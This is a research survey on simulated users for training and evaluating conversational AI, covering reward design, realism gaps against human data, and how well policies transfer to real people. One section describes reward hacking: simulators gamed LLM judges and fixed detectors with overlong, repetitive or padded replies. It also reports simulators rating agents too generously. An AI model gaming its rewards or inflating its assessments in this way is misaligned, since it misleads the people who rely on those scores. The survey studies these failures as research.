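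If quality were added to the other terms instead of multiplying them, the user who writes the assistant's replies would score 2.2. That would equal the polished user's total and beat the 2.05 of the user who leaves early, although nobody could use the conversation to train or test an assistant. With multiplication, a conversation that fails the basic check scores zero. This matters because some of the faults the check catches can raise the other terms. Copying the instructions, for example, is an easy way to mention everything in them. Oddly, a conversation that passes the check but covers nothing, sounds artificial and ends early scores −0.2, which is less than a failed check.

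The judge's list is also more detailed than the simulator's instructions. The simulator might be told only to sort out a damaged purchase. Paraphrasing that instruction would cover little of the list, so the simulator has to work out what such a customer would ask.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, ends explicitly, covers at least 80% of the points and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator and 80% for real users. Reinforcement learning made the simulator better at following instructions but somewhat less realistic. A detector trained specifically to recognize it gave it an average 25% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9% afterward.

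### Trust and patience that change

A simulated partner in a relationship needs to do more than sound human and cover a task. If the assistant breaks a promise, the partner's trust should fall and stay low for a while, even if the partner's next message is polite.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates what a person thinks and feels from how they say it. Its simulator learns to describe six aspects of the user's hidden state: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. For example, a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" and a blunt "bad idea" express the same disagreement. A model that imitates the wording may copy a user's emojis but take the opposite side, and Wu and colleagues observed this in fine-tuned models.

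HumanLM rewards the simulator separately for each of the user's states, because a single reward for the whole reply doesn't show which part to fix. Suppose the real user feels sorry for wildfire victims, opposes the government's policy and is sarcastic about it. A reply that gets only the sympathy right may earn as much as one that gets only the sarcasm right. In each training batch, the model therefore describes one state, such as the user's stance, and a judge scores how well the description fits the real reply. Other examples in the batch train the reply itself. The finished simulator reasons about these states before it writes its reply.

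With this method, a simulated friend can be hurt and still write "no worries". But the judge checks each state against a single real reply, and no part of the reward compares the friend's current feelings with their earlier ones. The friend's hurt could disappear after one kind sentence without penalty, unless the next real reply shows that it should have lasted.

TRACER adds the missing connection over time. Chen and colleagues trained it on 8,040 real customer service conversations. Before each message, the simulator writes a short rationale and a score for how willing the customer is to go ahead. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had estimated the same scores for the real customers from the full transcripts. The reward has three parts: one for the correct format, one for ending on the same score as the real customer, and one for taking a similar path. The path reward is

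$$R_{\text{path}} = \eta \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|\hat T - T|}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ and $\hat T$ are the numbers of turns in the real and the simulated conversation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $D$ is the total difference between the two series of scores after *dynamic time warping*, which stretches one series to fit the other without changing the order. A customer who comes around a turn earlier than the real one therefore loses little. The factor $\eta$ lowers the reward when the simulated scores barely change.

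Suppose a wary customer's scores are 2, 2, 3, 4, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A simulated customer with 2, 3, 4 follows the same path faster. The difference $D$ is 0, so only the missing turn lowers the reward, which is $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$. A simulated customer with 4, 4, 4 is willing from the start, so $D = 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5$, and the reward is $e^{-1.375} \approx 0.25$ even before $\eta$ lowers it further. Both simulated customers end on 4, so a reward for the outcome alone would be the same for both, even though only the first had to be won over.

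TRACER also gives a turn less credit in a good conversation, and more blame in a bad one, if the simulated scores stray from the real ones at or after that turn.

Simulated customers trained with fine-tuning alone left their contact details in only 12% of sessions. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 50%, close to the 51% for real customers. Because the reward includes the final score, the match shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulated customers decide for the right reasons.

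For relationships, the same method could track trust instead of willingness to buy. But the real path was a reaction to a particular conversation. If the assistant is ruder this time, a realistic partner should leave that path, but the reward pulls the simulated one back to it. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by using an assistant that follows a fixed procedure with little variation. They also checked 449 reactions to different sales strategies against the majority view of three annotators. TRACER lowered its score in 89% of the cases where most annotators expected a fall and raised it in 81% of those where most expected a rise. This is encouraging evidence that TRACER responds to what the assistant says, at least in sales conversations.

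*MUSE* puts more weight on keeping the simulated user consistent. After the simulator is fine-tuned with the refined profiles, a reward model trained on expert ratings gives each of its messages 0, 0.5 or 1 for sounding human, fitting the profile and following from the conversation. The conversation's reward is the average score of the user's messages. The researchers reserve the hardest 10% of conversations for this stage, including those where users withhold information or change their minds.

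Averaging scores across messages can hide one implausible message. If nine messages score 1 and the tenth scores 0 because a furious customer forgives everything, the conversation still gets 0.9. Scoring messages against the user's profile can also penalize realistic change. If the profile describes a user as patient, a reward model may give a lower score when that user loses patience after the fifth useless answer, unless the profile mentions what wears them out.

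### How simulators game their own rewards

Simulators can learn to score well with the judges and detectors used to train them without becoming more like people. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations written by people. A judge compared the model's line with the real one and gave up to 2 points for similar meaning and complete information. The reward rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model could think before answering. But the average log-probability the model assigned to the real lines, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without thinking and to −10.2 with it.

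The model had learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm details nobody had questioned, ask needless clarifying questions, repeat recent lines word for word and put alternative replies in parentheses. Most of these tricks probably work because a reply that contains more is more likely to include whatever the real person said. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of them and added a reward for appropriate length, but the model found others. In a blind comparison, two annotators never preferred a line from the judge-trained models to the real one, though they had preferred the untrained model's line in 36.5% of cases.

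The gaming also defeats the purpose of the training, because a simulated friend who writes long messages and keeps reaffirming what the other person said is the same overly accommodating partner that a simple prompt produces.

Gandhi and colleagues propose dropping the judge and rewarding the model for the probability it gives to the real reply. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $z$ for the model's reasoning and $y$ for the real reply, training maximizes

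$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\bigr].$$

The model earns a reward for its reasoning only if that reasoning makes the person's actual reply more likely. Padding doesn't help, because the real reply is fixed. Annotators chose this model's reply over the real one 49.75% of the time, compared with 47.25% for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, a negligible difference in a sample of 100 conversations. Wang and colleagues found that a version of this reward worked less well than their own, but they left out the part of the objective that trains the reply directly, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

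A simulator can also learn to game a trained detector if the detector stays fixed. When Gul and colleagues trained against a fixed one, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They now retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that a trick stops working soon after it appears. This simulator passed as human with at least one of three test detectors in 72% of conversations, compared with 11% for the fixed detector and 14% or 25% for an LLM judge, depending on how the judge scored. Training without a naturalness reward gave 42%, so training on a reward the simulator could game made it less convincing than using no such reward.

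Turing-RL does use an LLM judge, and human judges still found an improvement. One likely reason is the size of the LLM judge, which has 397 billion parameters, compared with 9 billion in the failed attempts by Gul and colleagues and 3 billion in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. Gandhi and colleagues also noticed that the same tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude 4.5 Opus. Even with its large judge, Turing-RL had to cap the scores and penalize length.

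## Do simulated partners react as real people do?

Developers have mostly checked whether their simulators sound human, but a simulated partner can sound human and still behave in ways no person would. Suppose someone forgets a friend's birthday dinner and sends a one-line apology. A simulated friend might answer "lol no worries", which many people would type. Whether that answer is realistic depends on how people react in that situation and how much their reactions vary. Some would laugh it off, others would go quiet for a week, and a few would still mention it years later.

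A simulator can match people in how it sounds, how it reacts to a given act, and how its reactions vary across the people it plays. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model learning to apologize needs partners whose reactions are realistic and vary as real people's do, but researchers have measured both much less than style.

### The same customers, played by people and by models

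The broadest comparison comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people in the United States did so instead. They followed the same written instructions in 165 tasks and rated the agent afterward. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which shows how closely one group of people resembles another. Then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

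The researchers measured features of the customers' messages in four areas: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to errors. If a feature averages $s$ for the simulator and $h$ for people, its *Dice score* is the smaller average as a percentage of the midpoint between the two:

$$D = 100 \cdot \frac{\min(s, h)}{(s + h)/2}.$$

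People wrote turns of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. The midpoint of these rates is 15.0%, so the Dice score is $100 \times 1.0 / 15.0 \approx 6.7$, where 100 would mean identical averages. The score for each area is the mean of its Dice scores.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and with real customers. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and compute

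$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat p$ are success rates. Take an invented case with only two bins. On 100 easy tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the simulator and 80% with people. On 65 hard tasks, the rates are 40% and 25%. The error is then $(100/165) \times 0.10 + (65/165) \times 0.15 \approx 0.12$.

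The simulators also fill in the survey about the agent, and a rating score shows how close their answers come to people's. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of the four area scores, the rating score and $100 \times (1 - \text{ECE})$. For GPT-5.1, whose calibration error was 0.172, it is

$$\frac{47.3 + 77.4 + 73.3 + 88.1 + 72.1 + 82.8}{6} = 73.5.$$

Here are six of the 31 simulators, with the agreement between groups of people in the first row:

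| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
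| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, but it was still almost 17 points away. More capable models weren't reliably closer. The index rose from GPT-3.5-turbo (62.1) to GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. This trend is too uneven to assume that the models of late 2026 have closed the gap. Fine-tuning didn't close it for the four specialized simulators in the study.

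### Polite, forthcoming and easy to serve

GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o began with "Sure!", gave both in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

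In another example, which is closer to a relational reaction, a customer wants to add bags to a trip from New York to Chicago, but it is unclear which reservation is the right one. The human customer rejected the agent's proposal with "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the doubtful one. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the differences, so the examples don't show how common such behavior is.

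The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It performed better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but worse with the four specialized simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse performance to those simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realistic difficulty. This explanation is consistent with earlier tests, in which UserLM tended to leave out necessary information.

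Simulated customers also rated the interaction too generously. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like, GPT-5.1 gave ratings higher than people's by 55% of the scale. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, although it slightly underrated how often the agent had completed the task. A reward based on a simulated user's opinion, as in RLVER, could contain the same error.

τ-bench's own automatic check was no substitute for people's opinions. It marks a task as solved if the final state of the database matches the expected one and as failed otherwise. People considered 70.6% of the supposed failures successful, and they judged a third of the supposed successes to be failures or only partly successful. Part of the disagreement comes from requests that company policy didn't allow. A customer may count a clearly explained refusal as a failure even though the agent did what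 it should.

### What the index leaves out

The error-reaction score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all of a customer's turns, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A customer who writes "I'd like the red one instead" adds to the count. GPT-5.1's score of 88.1 therefore means that it used such language about as often as people did overall. It could have got that score without reacting to any of the agent's mistakes.

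The Dice score also compares only averages. If half the customers were polite in 30% of their turns and the other half never were, the average would be 15%. A simulator that played every customer as polite in 15% of turns would still get a perfect 100.

The human data also has weaknesses. A person paid to play an annoyed passenger hasn't missed a flight or lost money, so real customers may well be angrier. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the human conversations that passed a quality screening by GPT-5. When they checked the screening on 51 conversations, it had rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the rejected participants were the more awkward ones, the remaining sample makes people seem less awkward than they are.

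Telling a simulator to be less agreeable had mixed effects. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Default prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
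| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it also became too hesitant and showed less emotion than before, despite the instruction to get frustrated. This result shows that a developer who fixes one visible fault should measure the others again, but a single prompt and model are not enough to conclude that prompting never works.

### Ranking assistants with simulated users

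Dou and colleagues are more favorable in SimulatorArena, where they consider their profile-based simulator a practical alternative to human evaluation. Its correlations with human ratings were 0.77 in math tutoring and 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about \$0.10, compared with \$5.33 or \$6.50 for one with a person, depending on the task.

The simulator contributed more of the remaining error for documents than for math. When the same judge model rated the conversations with real people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for math and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the people with simulated users lowered the correlation by 0.06 for math and 0.19 for documents, where users bring more of their own wishes and background.

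The basic simulators had the same faults that Zhou and colleagues found. In math tutoring, people wrote 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o with a basic prompt and reasoning wrote 89.5. Adding a profile of how the user interacts, with a target range for message length, reduced this to 23.5. The simulator still often failed to make grammar mistakes or avoid formal mathematical notation when the profile called for it. Adding more details to a profile made the simulator worse at following the ones about interaction.

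The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different properties of simulators. Dou and colleagues mainly tested whether simulated users rank assistants in the right order, which they can do even if they rate every assistant one point too high. The test used averages over 27 combinations of assistant and task type, which smooth out differences between individual users. Zhou and colleagues tested whether simulated customers behaved like people. They used a single agent with their human participants, so their data can't show whether the simulators would have ranked several agents correctly.

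The prompts differed too. Each SimulatorArena profile described one person, while Zhou and colleagues' revised prompt gave the same advice for every customer. This may be why the individual profiles worked better, but they also gave the simulator information about the conversation it had to reproduce, which a developer testing an assistant on new users wouldn't have.

SimulatorArena's document task may also have been an easy test of ranking. People gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings and rated only the two small Phi-3 models noticeably lower. A simulator could achieve part of its correlation just by rating those two lower.

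The results support using simulated users for a first comparison of assistants and having people check a smaller set of tasks, much as Zhou and colleagues recommend. But the results don't support treating a simulated user's reaction as a person's, which matters for relational training because it uses the reaction itself.

### Which people does the simulator resemble?

An average over all users can also hide large differences between groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. They compared the results with those of a GPT-4o customer. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each group of a given age had about 40 people, and each person did four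 tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with the calibration error in percentage points:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates didn't differ statistically significantly between the countries, but they did between the two American groups over all ages. The difference was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the group with the lower rate had only 22 people in that age range. Because Seshadri and colleagues selected the American groups by both race and dialect, they can't attribute the difference to dialect alone.

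Some of the calibration error comes from how the study chose its tasks. It ran each task five times with the simulated customer and picked three tasks for each success rate from 0% to 100%. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs in about a third of cases, so some tasks in the 0% group would have succeeded in further runs with the same simulator. The most striking difference was on the hardest tasks, where the success rate was 0% with the simulator and 30.8% with American participants. The way tasks were chosen may explain part of that difference. It doesn't explain why one group of people had more trouble than another, since the simulated results were the same for both.

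Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and attributed 62.2% of those with real customers to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Real customers misunderstand instructions or do only part of what the agent asks. An assistant tested only with simulated customers gets less practice at noticing these mistakes.

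Asking the simulated customer to be less polite made it more like speakers of African American Vernacular English and like Indian and Kenyan participants, but less like Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city improved calibration by 7.9 points for India but worsened it by 8.6 points for Kenya. The simulated conversations showed no obvious stereotypes in either case, so a developer reading them might not have noticed a problem.

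### Clients in counseling

Customer service involves little intimacy and usually no continuing relationship. Some studies directly compare simulated partners with real people in more personal situations, but they are smaller and mostly use old models.

Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, studied German students practicing online counseling. In 64 conversations another student played the client, and in 74 the client was Mixtral 8x7B, which was already old. Both kinds of client worked from the same case studies. A trained classifier then labeled every sentence:

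| Share of sentences | Human client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client: explaining and clarifying the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client: solving the problem | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Client: closing formalities | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Counselor: reflecting on facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counselor: steering the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |

The simulated clients quickly disclosed the problem given in their instructions and moved on to solutions, and the counselors then did less to steer the conversation. With human clients, the counselors asked more detailed follow-up questions, such as "How did he join your circle of friends?" A client who discloses readily therefore gives counselors fewer chances to practice drawing someone out. Part of the difference in the counselors' behavior may have other causes, because the conversations with simulated and human clients took place on different platforms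 and the simulated clients also talked to students from another university.

The human clients were students playing a role, so even this study doesn't compare a simulated client with someone seeking help. *PatientAct* (2026), which presents simulated therapy clients, relies on annotators' impressions. Ten annotators rated 80 conversations from four simulators on qualities such as whether the client opened up at a natural pace and whether the resistance felt authentic. None of the conversations involved a real client. GPT-5.4, given the same guidelines, ranked the simulators differently. The human ratings are probably the better guide, but they only show which simulated client best matches the annotators' idea of a client.

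*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticizes existing simulators of support seekers for portraying mostly cooperative people who accept advice and talk freely about themselves. Its simulator learns from online support groups on Reddit, where people ask for help with real problems. These posts are a better source for resistance to advice than a prompt is. Like any recording, though, they don't show how the same person would have reacted to a different reply.

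There is even less evidence that simulated users react to humanlike assistants as real people do. Ibrahim and colleagues used simulated users in 2025 to evaluate anthropomorphic behavior over several turns, but Dou and colleagues list this among the benchmarks that don't systematically evaluate the simulator. It is therefore still unclear whether simulated users are as likely as real users to warm to an assistant that claims to have missed them, or to find it creepy.

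### Angry words and conciliatory moves

Research on conflict comes closest to measuring a reaction to a given act. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, used 248 recorded arguments between people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer had ordered a sports jersey for a sick nephew, and the two disagreed about a refund, bad reviews and an apology. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had the same argument with a copy of itself, with personalities drawn from the same distribution as the people's.

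A turn counts as competitive if it threatens the other side or appeals to rules and fairness. The escalation ratio is the share of the partner's non-competitive turns that a speaker answers competitively:

$$\text{Escalation} = \frac{N(\text{non-competitive} \to \text{competitive})}{N(\text{non-competitive})}.$$

If the seller makes ten calm remarks and the buyer answers three of them with threats, the buyer's escalation ratio is 0.3. De-escalation is a non-competitive answer to a competitive turn.

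All three models returned cooperative moves more consistently than people did. GPT-4o mini escalated readily and Claude hardly ever did, while people mixed escalation and de-escalation. So a model being trained to calm an angry partner would get very different practice depending on whether GPT-4o mini or Claude played the partner, and neither would react as people do.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same arguments, measured how much anger the speakers expressed. All four models sounded angrier than people. People averaged 0.286 on the anger scale; GPT-4.1 scored 0.183 higher and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.367 higher. So simulated partners aren't always too nice, at least when they're instructed to be upset.

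Claude's results show why style and reaction need separate tests. It used the angriest language of the four models, and its tone was too hostile to match people's, but its mix of threats, proposals and concessions was the closest to people's. In the later study it rarely escalated, which made its reactions too conciliatory.

Neither study fully isolates how a simulated partner reacts, because people argued with people and models with models. After a few turns, a simulated buyer was answering remarks that a human seller might never have made. A stricter test would stop a human argument partway through and compare the model's next turn with what many different people say at that point. The check of TRACER's simulated customers came closer, but it relied on annotators' expectations of how a customer would react.

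### What changes a simulated mind

The record is clearer for persuasion, because people can report whether a message changed their view. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair were to the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

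The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the poster in 58.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is a *Cohen's kappa*, or share of the possible improvement over chance, of $(0.589 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.178$. The weakest model's kappa was 0.079. Some of this failure is understandable, since the models knew nothing about the posters beyond the post, and another person might not have guessed much better. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

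People were more likely to accept replies that brought in new content, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals convinced people 41.7% of the time and the models 24.3%. Only about 60 replies made such appeals, so the exact difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, a simulated friend may react too weakly to an appeal to shared feeling.

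A model seems to give in more easily when asked to play a person than when asked to predict that person's reaction. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unconvincing reply in 37.6% of all cases. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it wrongly predicted acceptance in 8.6%.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs throughout conversations with GPT-5. People rated their agreement with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid, at the start and after every message from the model. In the 84 conversations analyzed for patterns, about half of the people barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back.

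Prompted simulators could change their beliefs without being given an argument. Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5's arguments with one repeated sentence stating that the claim was true or false. On average, an ordinary prompted simulator changed its belief more in response to this sentence than to the arguments. In one case, its agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after the repeated sentence, even though that sentence called the claim false. The researchers didn't test the sentence on people, but probably few would react this way.

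They built an alternative that stores the simulated person's beliefs as probabilities in a network. Each argument changes the probabilities by a fixed rule, and a language model then puts the result into words. This simulator's beliefs changed less in response to the repeated sentence than to real arguments. An LLM judge scored its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for people's conversations and 64.7 for the ordinary simulator's. Like other LLM judges' ratings, these scores are weaker evidence than a comparison with what people did.

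### A realistic spread of reactions

Moore and colleagues also made that comparison, and their results show that a common measure can easily miss the spread. They matched simulated and real people who started with similar beliefs about one claim, then calculated how far apart their final beliefs were. By this measure, every simulator predicted a person's final belief slightly better than another real person did. The average error was 0.143 for the new simulator, 0.145 for both prompted simulators and 0.151 for another person.

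The differences are too small to rank the simulators, but a simulator can have a smaller error than a human because it leaves out the stubborn and the easily persuaded. Suppose a third of people don't change their view, a third move by 20 points and a third by 40. A simulator that always moves by 20 is wrong by 13.3 points on average. A randomly chosen person is wrong by 17.8 points, because they may move by 40 when the person they are compared with doesn't move at all.

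People who react in less common ways often matter for relational behavior. If most friends forgive a late apology and a few end the friendship over it, a simulator that always plays the typical friend will never end the friendship. The arguments about the jersey suggest that simulators do narrow the range of reactions in this way. The course of people's anger varied widely between conversations, while the models' conversations were more alike. GPT-4.1 and Claude came closer to the human range than the other two models.

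Assigning personalities doesn't necessarily restore the missing variety, because the simulated people may differ from one another in ways that real people don't. In the 2026 study by Kwon and colleagues, more agreeable characters got worse deals with all three models, whereas no personality trait significantly predicted how good a deal real people got. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and none of the models reproduced that.

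## Does behavior learned with simulated partners carry over to real people?

A simulated partner can be useful for training without matching people in every respect. The direct test of its usefulness is to train a policy with it and then have people talk to the policy. Because this is expensive, many researchers have instead tested a policy with the same simulator it trained with. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) showed that this can be very misleading.

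### Booking flights and finding restaurants

The study fitted three simulated users to the same 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four spoken travel-booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, picks the user's reply from the system's last action alone. The Levin model adds some of the usual dialogue structure, and the Pietquin model also gives the user a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. With each simulator, the study trained a policy on 100,000 simulated bookings of a one-way flight, in which the policy had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time.

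The test score gave 25 points for each item obtained and another 25 for each item confirmed, and subtracted one point per system action. The policy trained with the bigram model averaged 129.9 when tested with that same model. This looked 20% better than the best of the four hand-designed systems, which had averaged 108.2 with real users. With the Pietquin model, the same policy averaged 62.9. The policies trained with the two better simulators still did well with the bigram model. The scores of all three policies were statistically indistinguishable there, so a developer who tested only with the bigram model would have had no reason to prefer one policy to another.

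The policy failed because it had learned to confirm items without asking a question. A booking system can confirm a destination in passing, by mentioning London and then asking for the date, and users in the recordings usually answered such turns. People have little reason to answer if the system mentions London and asks nothing, but the bigram model couldn't learn this and answered anyway. With the Pietquin model, the policy wasted several turns waiting for a reply.

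All three policies also began by asking for all four items at once. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real users to misunderstand this or hang up, but none of the simulators modeled those reactions. So although a *cross-simulator test*, which runs a policy with simulators it didn't train with, can expose a habit that works with only one simulator, it can't expose one that works with all of them but fails with people. No people tried these policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well even the best one would have done with them.

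Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, added the people. They built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task. Three chose what to say next from a hand-written agenda, and three had learned this from recorded conversations. The simulators also differed in how they put a choice into words: with templates, by retrieving something a real user had written, or by generating new text. One system trained with each simulator. Ten volunteers then rated the simulators by reading their conversations, and 100 crowdworkers tried each trained system and reported whether it had solved their problem:

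| Simulator used in training | Readers' rating of the simulator (1 to 5) | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98% | 82% | 81% |
| Agenda, retrieval | 3.74 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Agenda, generation | 3.36 | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 98% | 62% | 78% |
| Learned, retrieval | 4.01 | 97% | 57% | 82% |
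| Learned, generation | 2.64 | 80% | 46% | 61% |

The simulator that readers liked best produced only the fifth-best system for people. A system's success with its training simulator also predicted the human results poorly. The system that people found most successful ranked fifth on that measure, and the rank correlation with the human results was 0.14. Success averaged over all six simulators was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The exact figures should be treated with caution because there were only six systems, and some of the human results differ by less than their margins of error.

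The learned simulators were worse training partners because they covered fewer situations. They mostly followed the common paths in the recordings and, for example, seldom asked whether there was anything else on offer. The agenda-based simulator had an explicit rule for asking that question, so systems trained with it had practiced answering it. A simulator learned from human data can still be a poor training partner if it leaves out the less common things people do.

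### Why small errors add up

One unrealistic reply can make the rest of a simulated conversation unrealistic. If a simulated friend answers an apology with "no worries" when a real friend would have gone quiet, the model spends the remaining turns practicing a cheerful conversation that wouldn't have happened.

A simple bound shows how fast this can matter. Suppose a conversation has $H$ turns, each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the partner's opening message is the same in simulation and reality. Suppose also that, given the same conversation so far, the simulator's and the person's distributions over replies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of replies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The two replies can then be drawn jointly so that they are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

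By turn $t$, the partner has replied $t-1$ times. The simulated and the real conversation are therefore still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at least $1-(t-1)\varepsilon$. If they are identical, the policy's expected reward is the same in both. If they have separated, the rewards for that turn can differ by at most 1. Adding up the turns gives

$$\left|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{human}}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2},$$

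where $J$ is the expected total reward of the same policy with each partner.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the difference is at most 0.5 out of a possible 5 after five turns and 9.5 out of 20 after twenty, so four times as many turns allow nineteen times the error. Keeping the exact powers of $1-\varepsilon$ tightens the second figure to about 7.2, still more than a third of the total. If the reward for a turn also depends on the partner's reaction to it, each turn's reward depends on one more reply and the bound becomes $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$.

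The actual error may be smaller than these worst cases, because two conversations can use different words and go equally well, and a simulated friend who forgives too early may become realistic again two turns later. But a policy that leads in simulation may still be worse with people. If policy A beats policy B by 0.8 over five simulated turns, B could still be better with people, because each total may be off by 0.5 and the difference between them by as much as 1.0.

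An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is also optimistic. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns and people in 15%. If that difference held at the same points of the same conversations, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.34, and the bound for five turns would be at least 3.4 out of 5. Training could still work, since politeness may have no effect on the reward, but the bound would no longer offer useful assurance that it would.

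The bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is small on the conversations that the trained policy reaches. Developers usually measure a simulator's error on recorded conversations with older assistants, but the conversations change as training changes the policy. If the policy starts to admit mistakes and the older assistants never did, a simulator trained on the recordings has no examples of how people react to such admissions. Its error in these new conversations may be large even if its error on the recordings is tiny.

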